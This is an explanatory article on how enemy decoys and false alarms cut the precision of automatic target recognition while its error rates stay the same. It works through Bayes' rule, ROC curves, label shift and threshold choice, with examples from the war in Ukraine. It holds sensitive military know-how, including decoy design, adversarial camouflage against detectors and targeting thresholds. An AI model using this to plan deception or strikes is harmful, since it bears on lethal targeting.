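# Enemy control of target prevalence through decoys and false alarms

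## Real targets, decoys and the ways a recogniser can be wrong

Automatic target recognition is the use of software to find and label military objects in sensor data. Armed forces use it to pick out vehicles in drone video or to sort the contacts on a radar screen, usually with a human analyst checking the results. An enemy can make such a system much less useful just by putting more false objects in front of the sensor, without damaging the system or changing how it works.

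Trevor Alexander and Christopher Burlison, two US Army air defence officers, describe an example in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. A Russian drone crew in eastern Ukraine finds a launcher, a generator and the radar of a Patriot, the American system Ukraine relies on to stop ballistic missiles. Attack drones destroy the radar, and Russian state media celebrate. The next day a Patriot in the same area shoots down a missile, and Russian bloggers rewatch the footage and notice that the interceptors look like wood. The officers give no date, but a similar strike took place near Kharkiv in January 2026. A Russian war correspondent conceded that the drones had hit mock-ups, according to Charter 97's *Z-propagandist Told How The AFU Had The Russians Wrapped Around Its Finger* (2026).

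The sensing side is the one that runs the recogniser and decides whether to shoot, and the deceiving side is the one that supplies the real targets and the decoys. The recogniser, which judges the objects, can be a program, a person watching a screen, or both in sequence. People made the mistake in the Patriot story, but the arithmetic of such mistakes is the same for software.

A decoy is an object or signal made to pass for a real target. *Joint Publication 3-13.4*, from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, defines the term broadly, as an imitation of a person, object or phenomenon meant to deceive either the enemy's sensors or the people who evaluate what the sensors show. Clutter is everything else the sensor picks up that is not a target, such as a tractor, a patch of warm ground or a gap between two trees. Clutter can look as much like a tank as a decoy does, but nobody put it there to deceive,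 so the amount of it does not change in response to what the sensing side does.

### Searching the ground and defending the sky

Decoys matter both to an attacker looking for weapons on the ground and to a defender deciding which incoming drones or missiles to shoot at.

Euromaidan Press' *The drone hunting Ukraine’s Patriots uses Starlink to dodge jamming* describes Russian units using BM-35 drones, a smaller relative of the Shahed attack drone, to hunt for Patriots and HIMARS rocket launchers behind the front. Here the Russian units are the attacker. Ukrainian drone crews search for Russian guns and launchers in the same way, and come across Russian dummies. Most of what passes under the camera is clutter, and the attacker has some choice about where to look.

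Ukraine's air defenders have much less choice, because the attacker is the deceiving side and chose to launch almost everything they have to judge. Ukraine's forces destroyed more than 8,000 Russian drones and missiles in October 2026, compared with about 220 Shaheds in September and October 2022, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day*. Many of the drones that Russia launches are unarmed. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, describes two types, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Both carry a Luneburg lens, which sends radar waves back towards their source, so that a cheap drone returns a signal close to that of an armed Shahed. Maurin cites press reports that decoys make up half of the drones in a swarm.

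### From sensor data to an alarm

The textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* divides a traditional recogniser into two stages. A prescreener scans the whole image and picks out spots that differ from their surroundings. A classifier then rejects the spots that resemble background and labels the rest, for instance as tanks or trucks. The recogniser reports each object's position, its label and the label's estimated probability. Many newer systems do all this in one neural network, which takes in the full image and outputs boxes, each with a score.

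Such networks do not yet work well on military scenes off the shelf. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested six versions of YOLO, a widely used family of image detectors, and two of a rival design called DETR. They used 3,316 video frames from France and Norway showing people, cars and armoured vehicles, some partly behind trees. The best model scored nearly 30% on average precision, a summary measure of detection quality with a maximum of 100%, and every model performed poorly on small objects seen from the air. None of the models had been trained on military images, and the team concludes that such training is still essential, so a purpose-built recogniser should do better. The task was also easier than a real one in that the models had only to find a "vehicle". A tank and a van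 counted as the same thing, so the results do not measure how well the software would tell a tank from a wooden copy.

The score measures how strongly an object resembles a target. The recogniser flags every object that scores above a threshold, and each flag is an alarm. Suppose a tank scores 0.9, a tractor 0.4 and a shed 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, only the tank raises an alarm. With a threshold of 0.3, the tractor does too. Lowering the threshold flags more real targets, but also more objects that are not targets.

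In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) reviewed 53 publications on medical image analysis and found that roughly three quarters reported no rule for turning scores into decisions. They assume that the software in those studies chose the class with the highest score. With two classes whose scores add up to one, that amounts to a threshold of one half, even if nobody considered whether one half was sensible.

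### The four outcomes

Each object is either a real target or not, and the recogniser either flags it or does not. The table gives invented counts for a recogniser that has judged 200 objects, 50 of which are real targets.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Real target** | Correct detection: 45 | Miss: 5 |
| **Decoy or clutter** | False alarm: 15 | Correct rejection: 135 |

The detection rate is the share of real targets that the recogniser flags, here 45 out of 50, or 90%. Medical researchers call it sensitivity. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets that it flags, here 15 out of 150, or 10%. These two rates form the operating point, and moving the threshold changes both.

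Accuracy is the share of all objects that the recogniser gets right. In the example, that is 180 out of 200, or 90%. Accuracy is a poor guide when targets are rare. If one object in a hundred is real, a recogniser that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate.

Precision is the share of flagged objects that are real targets, here 45 out of 60, or 75%. It matters most to someone who has to act on an alarm, because it gives the chance that the flagged object is a real target. Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of real targets among all the objects the recogniser judges, here 50 out of 200, or 25%.

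Military engineers also use "false-alarm rate" to mean the number of false alarms per image, per hour or per square kilometre. These figures are easier to relate to a mission, but they depend on how much clutter the area holds and how the testers count. *Definitions and Performance Measures* points out that one rock in a video can produce 30 false alarms in a second, and the testers have to decide whether that is one mistake or thirty. The share of non-targets flagged avoids some of these problems if there is an agreed list of objects to judge. That list is difficult to draw up on open ground but much easier for a wave of drones, since each radar track can count as one object.

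### What the enemy controls

The detection rate uses only the top row of the table and the false-alarm rate only the bottom row, so adding objects to the bottom row need not change either rate. Precision uses the left-hand column, which includes objects from both rows, so it depends on how many objects each row holds. The recogniser and its threshold determine the operating point, but the enemy partly controls prevalence by deciding how many real targets to expose and how many decoys to set beside them. Prevalence also depends on the clutter in the landscape and on where the sensing side points its sensors.

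Measurements outside the military show how large the effect can be. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, studied a detector that scans stock-index futures for sudden price moves and treats each one as a sign of an economic announcement. They checked its detections against official calendars. On the first Fridays of the month, when 82% of the candidate dates had a real announcement, 91% of the detections were correct. On a wider set of business days, when only about 10% of the candidates had one, 18% of the detections were correct. The detector performed similarly in both sets. By the paper's counts, it caught 68% of the real announcements in the Friday set and 66% in the wider one, and it flagged 31% and 35% of the empty dates.

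Accuracy also changes with the mix. Godau and colleagues trained networks on 30 medical image tasks, then varied how common each class was in the test images until the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest. Although the networks were unchanged, their accuracy differed from its value on balanced data by up to 18 percentage points. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on each class, remained reliable.

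*AI4X Roadmap* (2025), a survey of AI in the sciences, notes that a classifier's error rates carry over to a new population only if the cases within each class stay similar. In medicine that means patients of similar age, sex and stage of disease. On a battlefield, the non-targets in the bottom row are very different from one another. Suppose a recogniser flags 4% of clutter, such as tractors, and 60% of a certain kind of dummy. Its false-alarm rate is 4% before the enemy puts out any dummies and 32% once there are as many dummies as pieces of clutter, although it treats every tractor and every dummy as it did before. So the claim that error rates stay the same holds for each kind of object taken separately, but a single false-alarm rate for all non-targets can rise because the enemy has changed the mix.

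### Changing the mix and changing the appearance

Besides using decoys, an enemy can alter a real target so that the recogniser misreads it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine distinguishes camouflage and concealment, which protect forces from detection, from decoys, which draw the adversary's attention away from the real forces.

Some camouflage is now designed to fool software. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020) presents a computed pattern that hides an aircraft from a YOLO detector. The operator of such a system reviews only what the software flags, so they never see an aircraft that it misses. In the table, the pattern moves real targets from the correct detections to the misses. This lowers the detection rate, which a test on aircraft carrying the pattern would show.

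Decoys add non-targets to the bottom row and leave the real targets unchanged. A recogniser that flagged 90% of real radars and 60% of wooden ones in testing may flag the same percentages in the field. Its user is still worse off if the field holds many more wooden radars than the test did, because the recogniser will flag more of them. Repeating the test would not reveal the problem, because the error rates would be the same.

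Armies combine these methods. In Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance*, a spokesperson for Ukraine's 42nd Brigade describes a damaged tank that Russian troops had disguised as the one that had been firing. The working tank stood in a shelter nearby, under much better camouflage. The wreck added a false target and the camouflage made the real one harder to detect, so real targets made up a smaller share of the objects a drone crew would notice.

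The textbook *Introduction to Electronic Warfare Modeling and Simulation* gives two classic uses of decoys, hiding valuable assets among decoys and making the enemy waste weapons. It adds two newer uses, provoking the enemy into exposing its defences and luring a guided weapon away from its target. Such lists draw mostly on experience of deceiving human crews and older sensors. Maurin, who founded a company that develops decoys, argues that they should now target the whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision, but describes their effect on automated classifiers as proposed rather than observed.

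The deceiving side can gain in three ways when a smaller share of the apparent targets is real. First, the sensing side may waste weapons on worthless objects. Second, it may spend attention on them even when it does not shoot. UNITED24 Media notes in an article on inflatable launchers that a drone operator who correctly suspects a decoy still has to deal with the uncertainty. Third, the sensing side may form a false picture of what the enemy has left, as the Russians did when they counted a wooden Patriot radar among their kills.

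## How added decoys lower precision while error rates stay the same

The number of correct alarms is the number of real targets multiplied by the detection rate, and the number of false ones is the number of non-targets multiplied by the false-alarm rate. Dividing the correct alarms by all alarms, with shares of all objects in place of counts, gives:

precision = (prevalence × detection rate) / (prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate)

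This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, which here is the alarm. Prevalence is the probability that an object is real before the recogniser judges it, and precision is the probability that it is real after an alarm.

A recogniser with a detection rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10 flags 90 of 100 real targets, however many other objects are present.

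| Non-targets | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 47% | 90% |
| 3,000 | 300 | 23% | 90% |

Accuracy stays at 90% for any mixture of targets and non-targets because the recogniser classifies 90% of each correctly. When the two success rates differ, accuracy moves towards the rate for the more common class, and it can rise while precision falls sharply. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the example of a classifier with a detection rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10. As prevalence falls from one half to one in a thousand, its accuracy rises from 85% to 90% and its precision falls from 89% to under 1%.

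### The odds form and the scaling rule

The same rule is easier to use with odds, which compare the number of real targets with the number of non-targets. Dividing correct alarms by false alarms gives:

odds after an alarm = odds before it × (detection rate / false-alarm rate)

The ratio in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more likely a target is to trigger an alarm than a non-target. In the example it is 0.90 / 0.10, or 9. With 100 targets and 100 non-targets, the odds that an object is a target are 1 to 1 before an alarm and 9 to 1 after it, which is a precision of 90%. With 1,000 non-targets, the odds are 1 to 10 before an alarm and 9 to 10 after it, or 47%. With 3,000, the odds after an alarm are 9 to 30, or 23%. Most alarms are false once non-targets outnumber targets by more than the likelihood ratio, here nine to one.

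The deceiving side can lower the odds that an object is a target, before any alarm sounds, by adding false objects or hiding real targets. With 100 targets and 1,000 non-targets, adding 9,000 false objects or hiding 90 of the targets lowers the odds from 1:10 to 1:100. Either way, precision falls to about 8%. Hiding targets is often more practical, and an army that camouflages its real launchers needs fewer dummies to get the same effect.

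If the enemy multiplies the non-targets by ten, the likelihood ratio must also grow tenfold to keep precision the same, from 9 to 90 in the example. Better detection can contribute little, because even perfect detection would only raise the ratio to 10. The false-alarm rate must therefore fall from 0.10 to 0.01. The recogniser then raises 10 false alarms on 1,000 non-targets and 90 correct alarms, which restores precision to 90%. Raising the threshold would also reduce false alarms, but it would miss more real targets, so keeping the detection rate at 0.90 requires a better recogniser or better sensor data.

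Adding decoys also lowers the precision of a much stronger classifier, though it takes somewhat more of them. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example in which precision falls from 94.4% when half the cases are positive to 47.2% when 5% are, with the classifier and its threshold unchanged. Those figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 17, nearly twice that of the recogniser above, yet more than half of the alarms are false when non-targets outnumber targets by nineteen to one.

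Adding decoys also makes an unflagged object less likely to be a real target. With 100 non-targets, 10 of the 100 unflagged objects are real targets. With 3,000 non-targets, 10 of the 2,710 unflagged objects are, or fewer than one in 250. This helps a commander little, because 10 targets go undetected in both cases.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) examines this problem in software that reads a computer network's logs and raises an alarm at signs of a break-in. Its hypothetical example is a small site with a few dozen computers, which write about 1,000,000 log records a day. Intruders make two break-in attempts a day, each leaving traces in about ten records. If the software judges the records in groups of ten, it processes 100,000 events a day, two of which are break-in attempts.

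Suppose the software catches every break-in and flags only one harmless event in 100,000. It raises about three alarms a day, and two are correct, a precision of 66%. If it catches only 70% of the break-ins, precision drops to 58%. If it catches all of them but flags one harmless event in 1,000, a rate that would look excellent in most test reports, it produces 100 false alarms a day and precision falls to about 2%.

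Axelsson concluded that such software was limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise break-ins, and that a useful system at this site needed a false-alarm rate below one in 100,000. Several systems with published test results had rates ten to a thousand times higher, and Axelsson estimated that only between about one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would have been real. A few of the best performers, however, came close to the requirement. Axelsson acknowledged that the number of break-ins was an assumption, but a site with ten times as many would still need a very low false-alarm rate.

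The "fallacy" in the title is judging a test by its error rates while forgetting how rare the condition is. Axelsson's example is a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, because a positive result multiplies the odds of illness, 1 to 9,999, by 99, which gives roughly 1 to 101. Erbacher (2022), at the US Army Research Laboratory, returned to the argument in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and found that people in the field still did not clearly understand how low a "low" false-alarm rate has to be.

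Axelsson's site has a low base rate because its legitimate users do so much harmless work. A military deceiver can lower the base rate deliberately by adding decoys designed to resemble real targets, whereas nobody creates the site's harmless events to lower the base rate or designs them to resemble break-ins.

### Measures that move with prevalence

Baygin and colleagues found that half of 22 common performance measures change with prevalence even when the error rates stay the same. These include precision, accuracy and the F1 score, which combines precision with the detection rate. The likelihood ratio and balanced accuracy are among the measures that don't change.

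The ROC curve also stays the same. It plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold, and each rate depends on only one class of object. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) derives the curve from the distribution of scores within each class, using a formula that does not include the number of objects in each class. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen non-target. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

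The precision-recall curve plots precision against the detection rate, also called recall, so the curve falls when non-targets multiply. Average precision, the measure Liezenga and colleagues used for their image detectors, summarises this curve in one number. Baygin and colleagues generated scores for 100 positive and 100 negative cases, then built a second data set with 99 copies of every negative score. The area under the ROC curve was 0.866 in both sets, but average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354. Copying the negatives is statistically equivalent to an enemy putting out 99 identical dummies where there used to be one. The ranking was still informative, since a random ranking of the enlarged set would have an average precision of about 0.01.

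The number of false alarms per hour or per square kilometre rises with the number of non-targets. If the enemy hides targets without adding any objects, prevalence falls but the hourly number of false alarms does not change. Some military test reports use the name "ROC curve" for a plot based on these counts. *An Application-Agnostic Automatic Target Recognition System Using Vision Language Models* (2024) describes a system for finding munitions on runways, tested on 21 runway layouts with 410 items to find. Its curves plot the probability of detection against the density of false alarms on the ground. Scattering more debris or dummies over the same runway would shift such a curve, but a true ROC curve would not change if the new objects resembled the old ones.

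*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) argues that medical research concentrates on sensitivity and specificity (one minus the false-alarm rate), although a clinician with a test result needs the predictive values, one of which is precision. Someone deciding whether to fire at a flagged object also needs to know the precision. But a precision figure from one setting can be badly wrong in another. Huang and colleagues' financial detector had a precision of 91% on first Fridays and 100% on a calendar of central bank meetings. The average of the two is 95.5%, but the measured precision on the wider set of business days was 18.3%. Bayes' rule, given the prevalence on those days, predicted 17.7%.

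The detector had perfect precision on the meeting calendar because every one of the 140 dates had a real announcement, which left it no chance to raise a false alarm. Its precision there therefore didn't reflect its high false-alarm rate. A recogniser tested on a range where nearly every object is a genuine vehicle would look equally good. Huang and colleagues also simulated two detectors whose thresholds appeared equally strict but whose false-alarm rates were 36% and 0.27%. When one candidate in fifty was real, their precision was 5% and 88% respectively.

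### Why a decoy does more damage than a tractor

The arithmetic so far has assumed that the recogniser is as likely to reject an added object as any other non-target. A decoy maker tries to build objects that it is less likely to reject. Suppose a recogniser flags 90% of real targets and 1% of clutter, and the enemy adds 100 decoys that each have a 60% chance of being flagged as targets.

| | Number | Share flagged | Alarms |
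|---|---|---|---|
| **Real targets** | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| **Clutter** | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| **Decoys** | 100 | 60% | 60 |

Before the enemy adds decoys, 90 of the recogniser's 100 alarms are correct. Afterwards, 90 of 160 are correct, or 56%. The average false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 6.4%, because 70 of the 1,100 non-targets now set off the recogniser.

The drop in prevalence from 9.1% to 8.3% causes very little of this loss. Adding 100 pieces of clutter instead of the decoys would have lowered precision only to 89%. Each decoy causes as many false alarms as 60 pieces of clutter, so the enemy would need 6,000 more tractors and sheds to match 100 decoys. Decoys are practical because so few are needed. In the first example, lowering precision to 47% took 900 extra objects, and few armies would build that many to protect 100 vehicles.

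In the same example, removing every false alarm on clutter would raise precision only from 56% to 60%. To get back to 90% without reducing the clutter alarms, the recogniser would have to reject all 100 decoys. A programme that focuses on telling tanks from tractors can therefore report steady progress while precision in the field barely improves.

For decoys alone the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.60, or 1.5, compared with 90 for clutter. An alarm is therefore good evidence that an object is not a tractor but weak evidence that it is not a decoy. For a perfect decoy the ratio is 1, and an alarm does not change the odds between target and decoy. *Timely NextG Communications with Decoy Assistance against Deep Learning-based Jamming* (2024) models a case close to this limit. A jammer uses a neural network to detect transmissions on a radio channel, and the defenders send decoy messages that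 may trigger it. A decoy message is a real signal, so the network is correct to detect it, but the jammer can still waste energy on it.

Medical researchers call the general phenomenon the spectrum effect. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* notes that a test's specificity varies with the other illnesses found in patients without the target disease. Those illnesses act as decoys. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) states that a test developed where a disease is common will typically show lower sensitivity and higher specificity where the disease is rare. This helps doctors somewhat, because each healthy person becomes less likely to test positive as healthy people become more numerous. By contrast, an enemy who adds good decoys lowers prevalence and raises the false-alarm rate.

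### Label shift, a changed mix and a new kind of decoy

Whether old test results still apply depends on what the enemy has changed. The simplest case is label shift, in which the proportions of the classes change but the objects within each class look the same as before. *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (2022) defines it by the condition that each appearance has the same probability within a given class in training and in use. Ten times as many tractors and sheds, with the same ratio of tractors to sheds, would be a label shift, and so would hiding targets at random.

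Adding decoys to clutter changes the mix of non-targets. The table below compares the two changes, starting from 100 targets and 1,000 pieces of clutter and using the error rates from the last example. The values for the area under the ROC curve assume that the scores of each kind of object follow bell curves of equal width.

| | At the start | 9,000 more pieces of clutter | 100 decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
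| Prevalence | 9.1% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Detection rate | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Average false-alarm rate | 1% | 1% | 6.4% |
| Likelihood ratio | 90 | 90 | 14 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.974 |
| Accuracy | 98% | 99% | 93% |
| Precision | 90% | 47% | 56% |

The decoys reduce the area under the ROC curve by only about 0.02, while precision falls by 34 percentage points. The area changes little because clutter still makes up ten elevenths of the non-targets, and the recogniser still ranks nearly all of it below the targets. Someone monitoring only the area could easily mistake its small drop for noise.

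Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, warned that when prevalence changes, the ROC curve may not predict performance if a class contains subclasses whose frequencies vary at different rates, or if the features cause the class. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, replied that in many problems the class causes the features. For example, when an infection spreads, more patients are ill, but the illness causes the same symptoms as before, so the error rates stay the same. Target recognition is mostly of this kind, since the type of target, such as a tank, determines its appearance.

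Fawcett and Flach conceded that error rates can change when a class contains subclasses and their proportions shift. Their example was mobile phone fraud, where the legitimate customers include business users, teenagers and people who keep a phone for emergencies. If one group grows faster than the rest, the false-alarm rate for all legitimate customers can change even though no group has changed its behaviour. Decoys and clutter are likewise subclasses of non-targets, and the enemy controls how fast the number of decoys grows. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (2025) found a similar instability in a medical model where several groups of causes could lead to the same outcome. Sensitivity and specificity rose or fell in every scenario where the mix of causes changed.

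A tester can handle a changed mix by treating decoys as a separate class. With three classes (targets, clutter and decoys), adding decoys is again a label shift, which changes only the class proportions, so the test results for each class still apply. Precision is then the number of flagged targets divided by the number of flagged objects in all three classes. The sensing side needs to know how often its recogniser flags each kind of decoy and roughly how many of each kind the enemy has put out. The number of decoys is much harder to get, because the enemy conceals it and can change it overnight.

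This repair fails for a decoy that appeared in neither the training images nor the tests. Researchers call it open-set label shift when a new class appears in use and the known classes look the same as before. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) gives the example of a classifier trained only on dogs and cats that is given an image of a monkey. It must answer "dog" or "cat", and both are wrong. A recogniser trained only on tanks and background must likewise label a new inflatable tank as one or the other, and the test results don't measure how often it will choose "tank". If the 100 decoys in the example were of an unknown type, the sensing side could work out only that precision was between 45%, if the recogniser flagged all of them, and 90%, if it flagged none.

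Collecting more examples narrows the gap slowly. In *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025) worked on confusers, which are objects that a recogniser may mistake for its targets. They used images from synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture of the ground from a moving antenna. They point out that no dataset can cover every small deviation in live use and that radar images are especially expensive to collect. Simulators can generate more images, but these do not match measured ones perfectly, which causes problems for models trained only on simulations.

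Tests can also hide the problem by using the same harmless background throughout. Axelsson suspected that this had happened in an evaluation of intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US defence research agency. Detection rates dropped sharply on attacks that were new to the software, but false-alarm rates did not rise to match. Axelsson thought the organisers had varied the attacks between training and testing but not the harmless traffic, though the available data could not confirm this.

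In war, familiar objects and new ones are likely to change together, since an army may move into different terrain and introduce a new decoy in the same month. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (2025) shows that the conditions earlier researchers relied on for label shift are then no longer enough to identify the new class from the data. Its own solution assumes that some model could separate the new class from the known ones, which is false if the decoy matches the real target closely enough on the enemy's sensors.

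## Choosing a threshold when the enemy sets the mix

When the enemy adds decoys, the sensing side can raise its threshold to waste fewer shots, but it will then miss more real targets. Signal detection theory gives the threshold that best balances these two errors and shows how much the enemy still gains when the sensing side uses that threshold. Researchers developed the theory in the 1950s from statistical decision theory, and a 1966 book by David Green and John Swets became its standard text.

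### Two overlapping sets of scores

Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, describes an observer who reduces all the evidence about an object to one number. For a recogniser, that number is the score. Real targets score higher on average, but scores vary from one object to the next, so some tractors outscore some tanks. In the standard model, the scores of targets and of non-targets each follow a bell curve, and the two curves have the same width. The separation between them is d′, pronounced "d prime":

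d′ = (mean target score − mean non-target score) / standard deviation

A tester can estimate d′ from a single operating point. If z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, then:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

A recogniser that flags 90% of targets and 10% of non-targets has a d′ of 2.6. The recogniser in the earlier decoy example flagged 90% of targets, 1% of clutter and 60% of decoys. Its d′ is 3.6 between targets and clutter but 1.0 between targets and decoys. A better decoy brings the d′ between targets and decoys closer to zero.

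d′ determines the ROC curve, and the threshold determines the point on it. With a d′ of 2, the area under the curve is 0.92. A threshold at the average non-target score then gives 98% detection and 50% false alarms. A threshold halfway between the non-target and target averages gives 84% and 16%, and one at the average target score gives 50% and 2%. The best point on the curve depends on prevalence.

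### The best threshold for a known mix

If every flag leads to a shot, the net value of a hit is what the sensing side gains by shooting at a real target instead of leaving it alone. This gain includes any harm the shot prevents, so a miss needs no separate penalty. The net loss from a false alarm is what the sensing side loses by shooting at a non-target instead of leaving it alone.

A shot pays if the chance that the object is real, multiplied by the net value of a hit, exceeds the chance that it is not, multiplied by the net cost of a false alarm. Combining this with Bayes' rule gives the best policy, which is to flag an object when:

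likelihood ratio > (non-targets / targets) × (net cost of a false alarm / net value of a hit)

Landy derives the rule from the values of the four outcomes, and TU Berlin's *The Bayes Decision Rule* derives the same threshold from their losses. The likelihood ratio here is the height of the target curve at a particular score divided by the height of the non-target curve at that score. The ratio for an alarm, used earlier, averages over every score above the threshold, so it is higher than the ratio at the threshold.

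If target and non-target scores follow bell curves of equal width, the best threshold is d′/2 + ln(R)/d′ standard deviations above the average non-target score, where R is the right-hand side of the rule and ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose d′ is 2, a false alarm does as much harm as a hit does good, and there are 100 real targets and 100 non-targets. R is then 1 and the best threshold is 1.0. If the enemy adds 800 false objects that score like the existing non-targets, prevalence falls from 50% to 10% and R rises to 9. The last two rows of the table show what happens if the enemy adds another 9,000.

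| Non-targets | Threshold | Targets hit | False alarms | Precision | Hits minus false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 (best) | 84 | 16 | 84% | 68 |
| 900 | 1.0 (unchanged) | 84 | 143 | 37% | −59 |
| 900 | 2.1 (best) | 46 | 16 | 74% | 30 |
| 9,900 | 1.0 (unchanged) | 84 | 1,571 | 5% | −1,487 |
| 9,900 | 3.3 (best) | 10 | 5 | 67% | 5 |

The enemy gains whether or not the sensing side adjusts its threshold. At the old threshold, the sensing side wastes 143 shots and would do better not to fire at all. Moving to the new optimum cuts the wasted shots to 16, but 54 of the 100 targets then survive, up from 16.

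With a well-chosen threshold, decoys do most of their damage by causing missed targets. Across the best rows, precision falls only from 84% to 67%, while detection falls from 84% to 10%. When cost equals value, the rule never flags an object that is more likely to be false than real, so precision cannot drop below one half. A commander who monitored only the share of shots that hit something real could therefore miss most of the decoys' effect.

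Decoys that resemble the target have this effect in much smaller numbers. In the earlier example with 100 targets and 1,000 pieces of clutter, the best threshold catches 88 targets with 7 false alarms. Adding 100 decoys with a d′ of 1.0 from the targets raises the best threshold, which then catches only 67 targets and still gives 29 false alarms.

Changing the threshold is technically easy. Suppose a network was trained on equal numbers of targets and non-targets, and its scores are accurate probabilities for that mix. A score of 0.5 then means a likelihood ratio of 1, and a score of 0.9 means a ratio of 9. Software that picks the higher-scoring class is therefore set for an even mix. If there are nine non-targets for each target, its user should raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9. Landy notes that human observers who set their own threshold usually move it in the right direction but not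 far enough.

The rule uses only the likelihood ratio, so it does not depend on bell curves. But if the two curves have different widths, they cross twice, and Landy shows that the best policy then has two cut-offs. Such a policy could help against a decoy whose reflector returns a stronger echo than any real drone, because an extremely strong echo would then be evidence against a real target. The figures for strict thresholds are less certain than the others, because few tests include enough non-targets to measure such small rates. A threshold of 3.3, for example, lets through about one non-target in 2,000.

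### The cost depends on what the shot hits

A false alarm on a plywood launcher wastes a munition and some time, and may reveal the shooter's position. A false alarm on a friendly vehicle or a civilian car can kill people. With 900 non-targets in the example above, suppose the weapon is a cheap drone and every non-target is a dummy, so the loss from hitting one is a tenth of the value of hitting a real target. The best threshold then flags 85% of the targets. If the loss is instead a hundred times the value of hitting a real target, the best threshold flags less than 1% of the targets.

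Real scenes contain both dummies and civilian vehicles. For each kind, the sensing side has to multiply the number present by the penalty for a false alarm and by the likelihood of the observed score, then add the results. Suppose that 891 of the 900 non-targets are dummies with a penalty of 0.1 each, nine are civilian vehicles with a penalty of 100 each, and all of them look alike to the recogniser. The dummies contribute 89 units and the civilian vehicles 900. The best threshold now catches 44% of the targets instead of 85%. Even a few civilian vehicles can affect the choice of threshold far more than the dummies do.

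Air defence often has the opposite problem, because a missile that gets through may destroy a power station. If a hit matters nine times as much as avoiding a false alarm, that cancels the nine-to-one ratio of non-targets to targets, and the best threshold returns to 1.0. The defender then fires 143 shots at false objects and is right to do so, which means a precision of 37% is not by itself a sign of a badly chosen threshold. Landy describes the same conflict for airport baggage screeners. Bombs are very rare, which calls for a strict threshold, but missing one is disastrous and an unnecessary search is only a nuisance, which calls for a lenient one.

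### Decoys that look identical

If a decoy looks exactly like the real target on the sensor in use, the two have the same score distribution and d′ is zero. Every score has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the ROC curve is a diagonal line. Raising the threshold rejects decoys and real targets in equal proportion, so it cannot improve precision.

The rule then reduces to one comparison for the whole group. Shooting at every such object is worthwhile if the number of real ones times the value of a hit exceeds the number of decoys times the harm of a false alarm. Otherwise the sensing side should shoot at none of them. With 100 real drones and 900 perfect decoys, shooting at all of them is worthwhile only if the value of a hit is more than nine times the harm of a false alarm. If it is exactly nine times, the break-even prevalence is 10%. Shooting at a random half would produce half the gain or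 half the loss, so it is never better than both shooting at all and shooting at none. A shortage of ammunition may force the sensing side to shoot at only some of the objects, but the recogniser cannot help choose which.

A decoy has to match the real target only on the sensor it is meant to fool. A foam drone may copy a Shahed's radar echo but not its heat, in which case adding an infrared sensor would make a useful threshold possible again.

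### Thresholds for an unknown mix

All of this assumes that the sensing side knows the ratio of non-targets to targets. The enemy conceals that ratio, so designers have looked for policies that do not need it.

One option is to fix the false-alarm rate and accept the resulting detection rate. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed in 1933 that, for any permitted false-alarm rate, a threshold on the likelihood ratio gives the highest possible detection rate. With a d′ of 2 and a permitted rate of 1%, the recogniser catches 37% of targets whatever the mix. This threshold is too strict when decoys are scarce, since at an even mix the best threshold catches 84%. The enemy can also still raise the number of false alarms by adding decoys, because 1% of 9,900 non-targets is 99 alarms. A new kind of decoy may also produce false alarms at a rate well above the permitted 1%.

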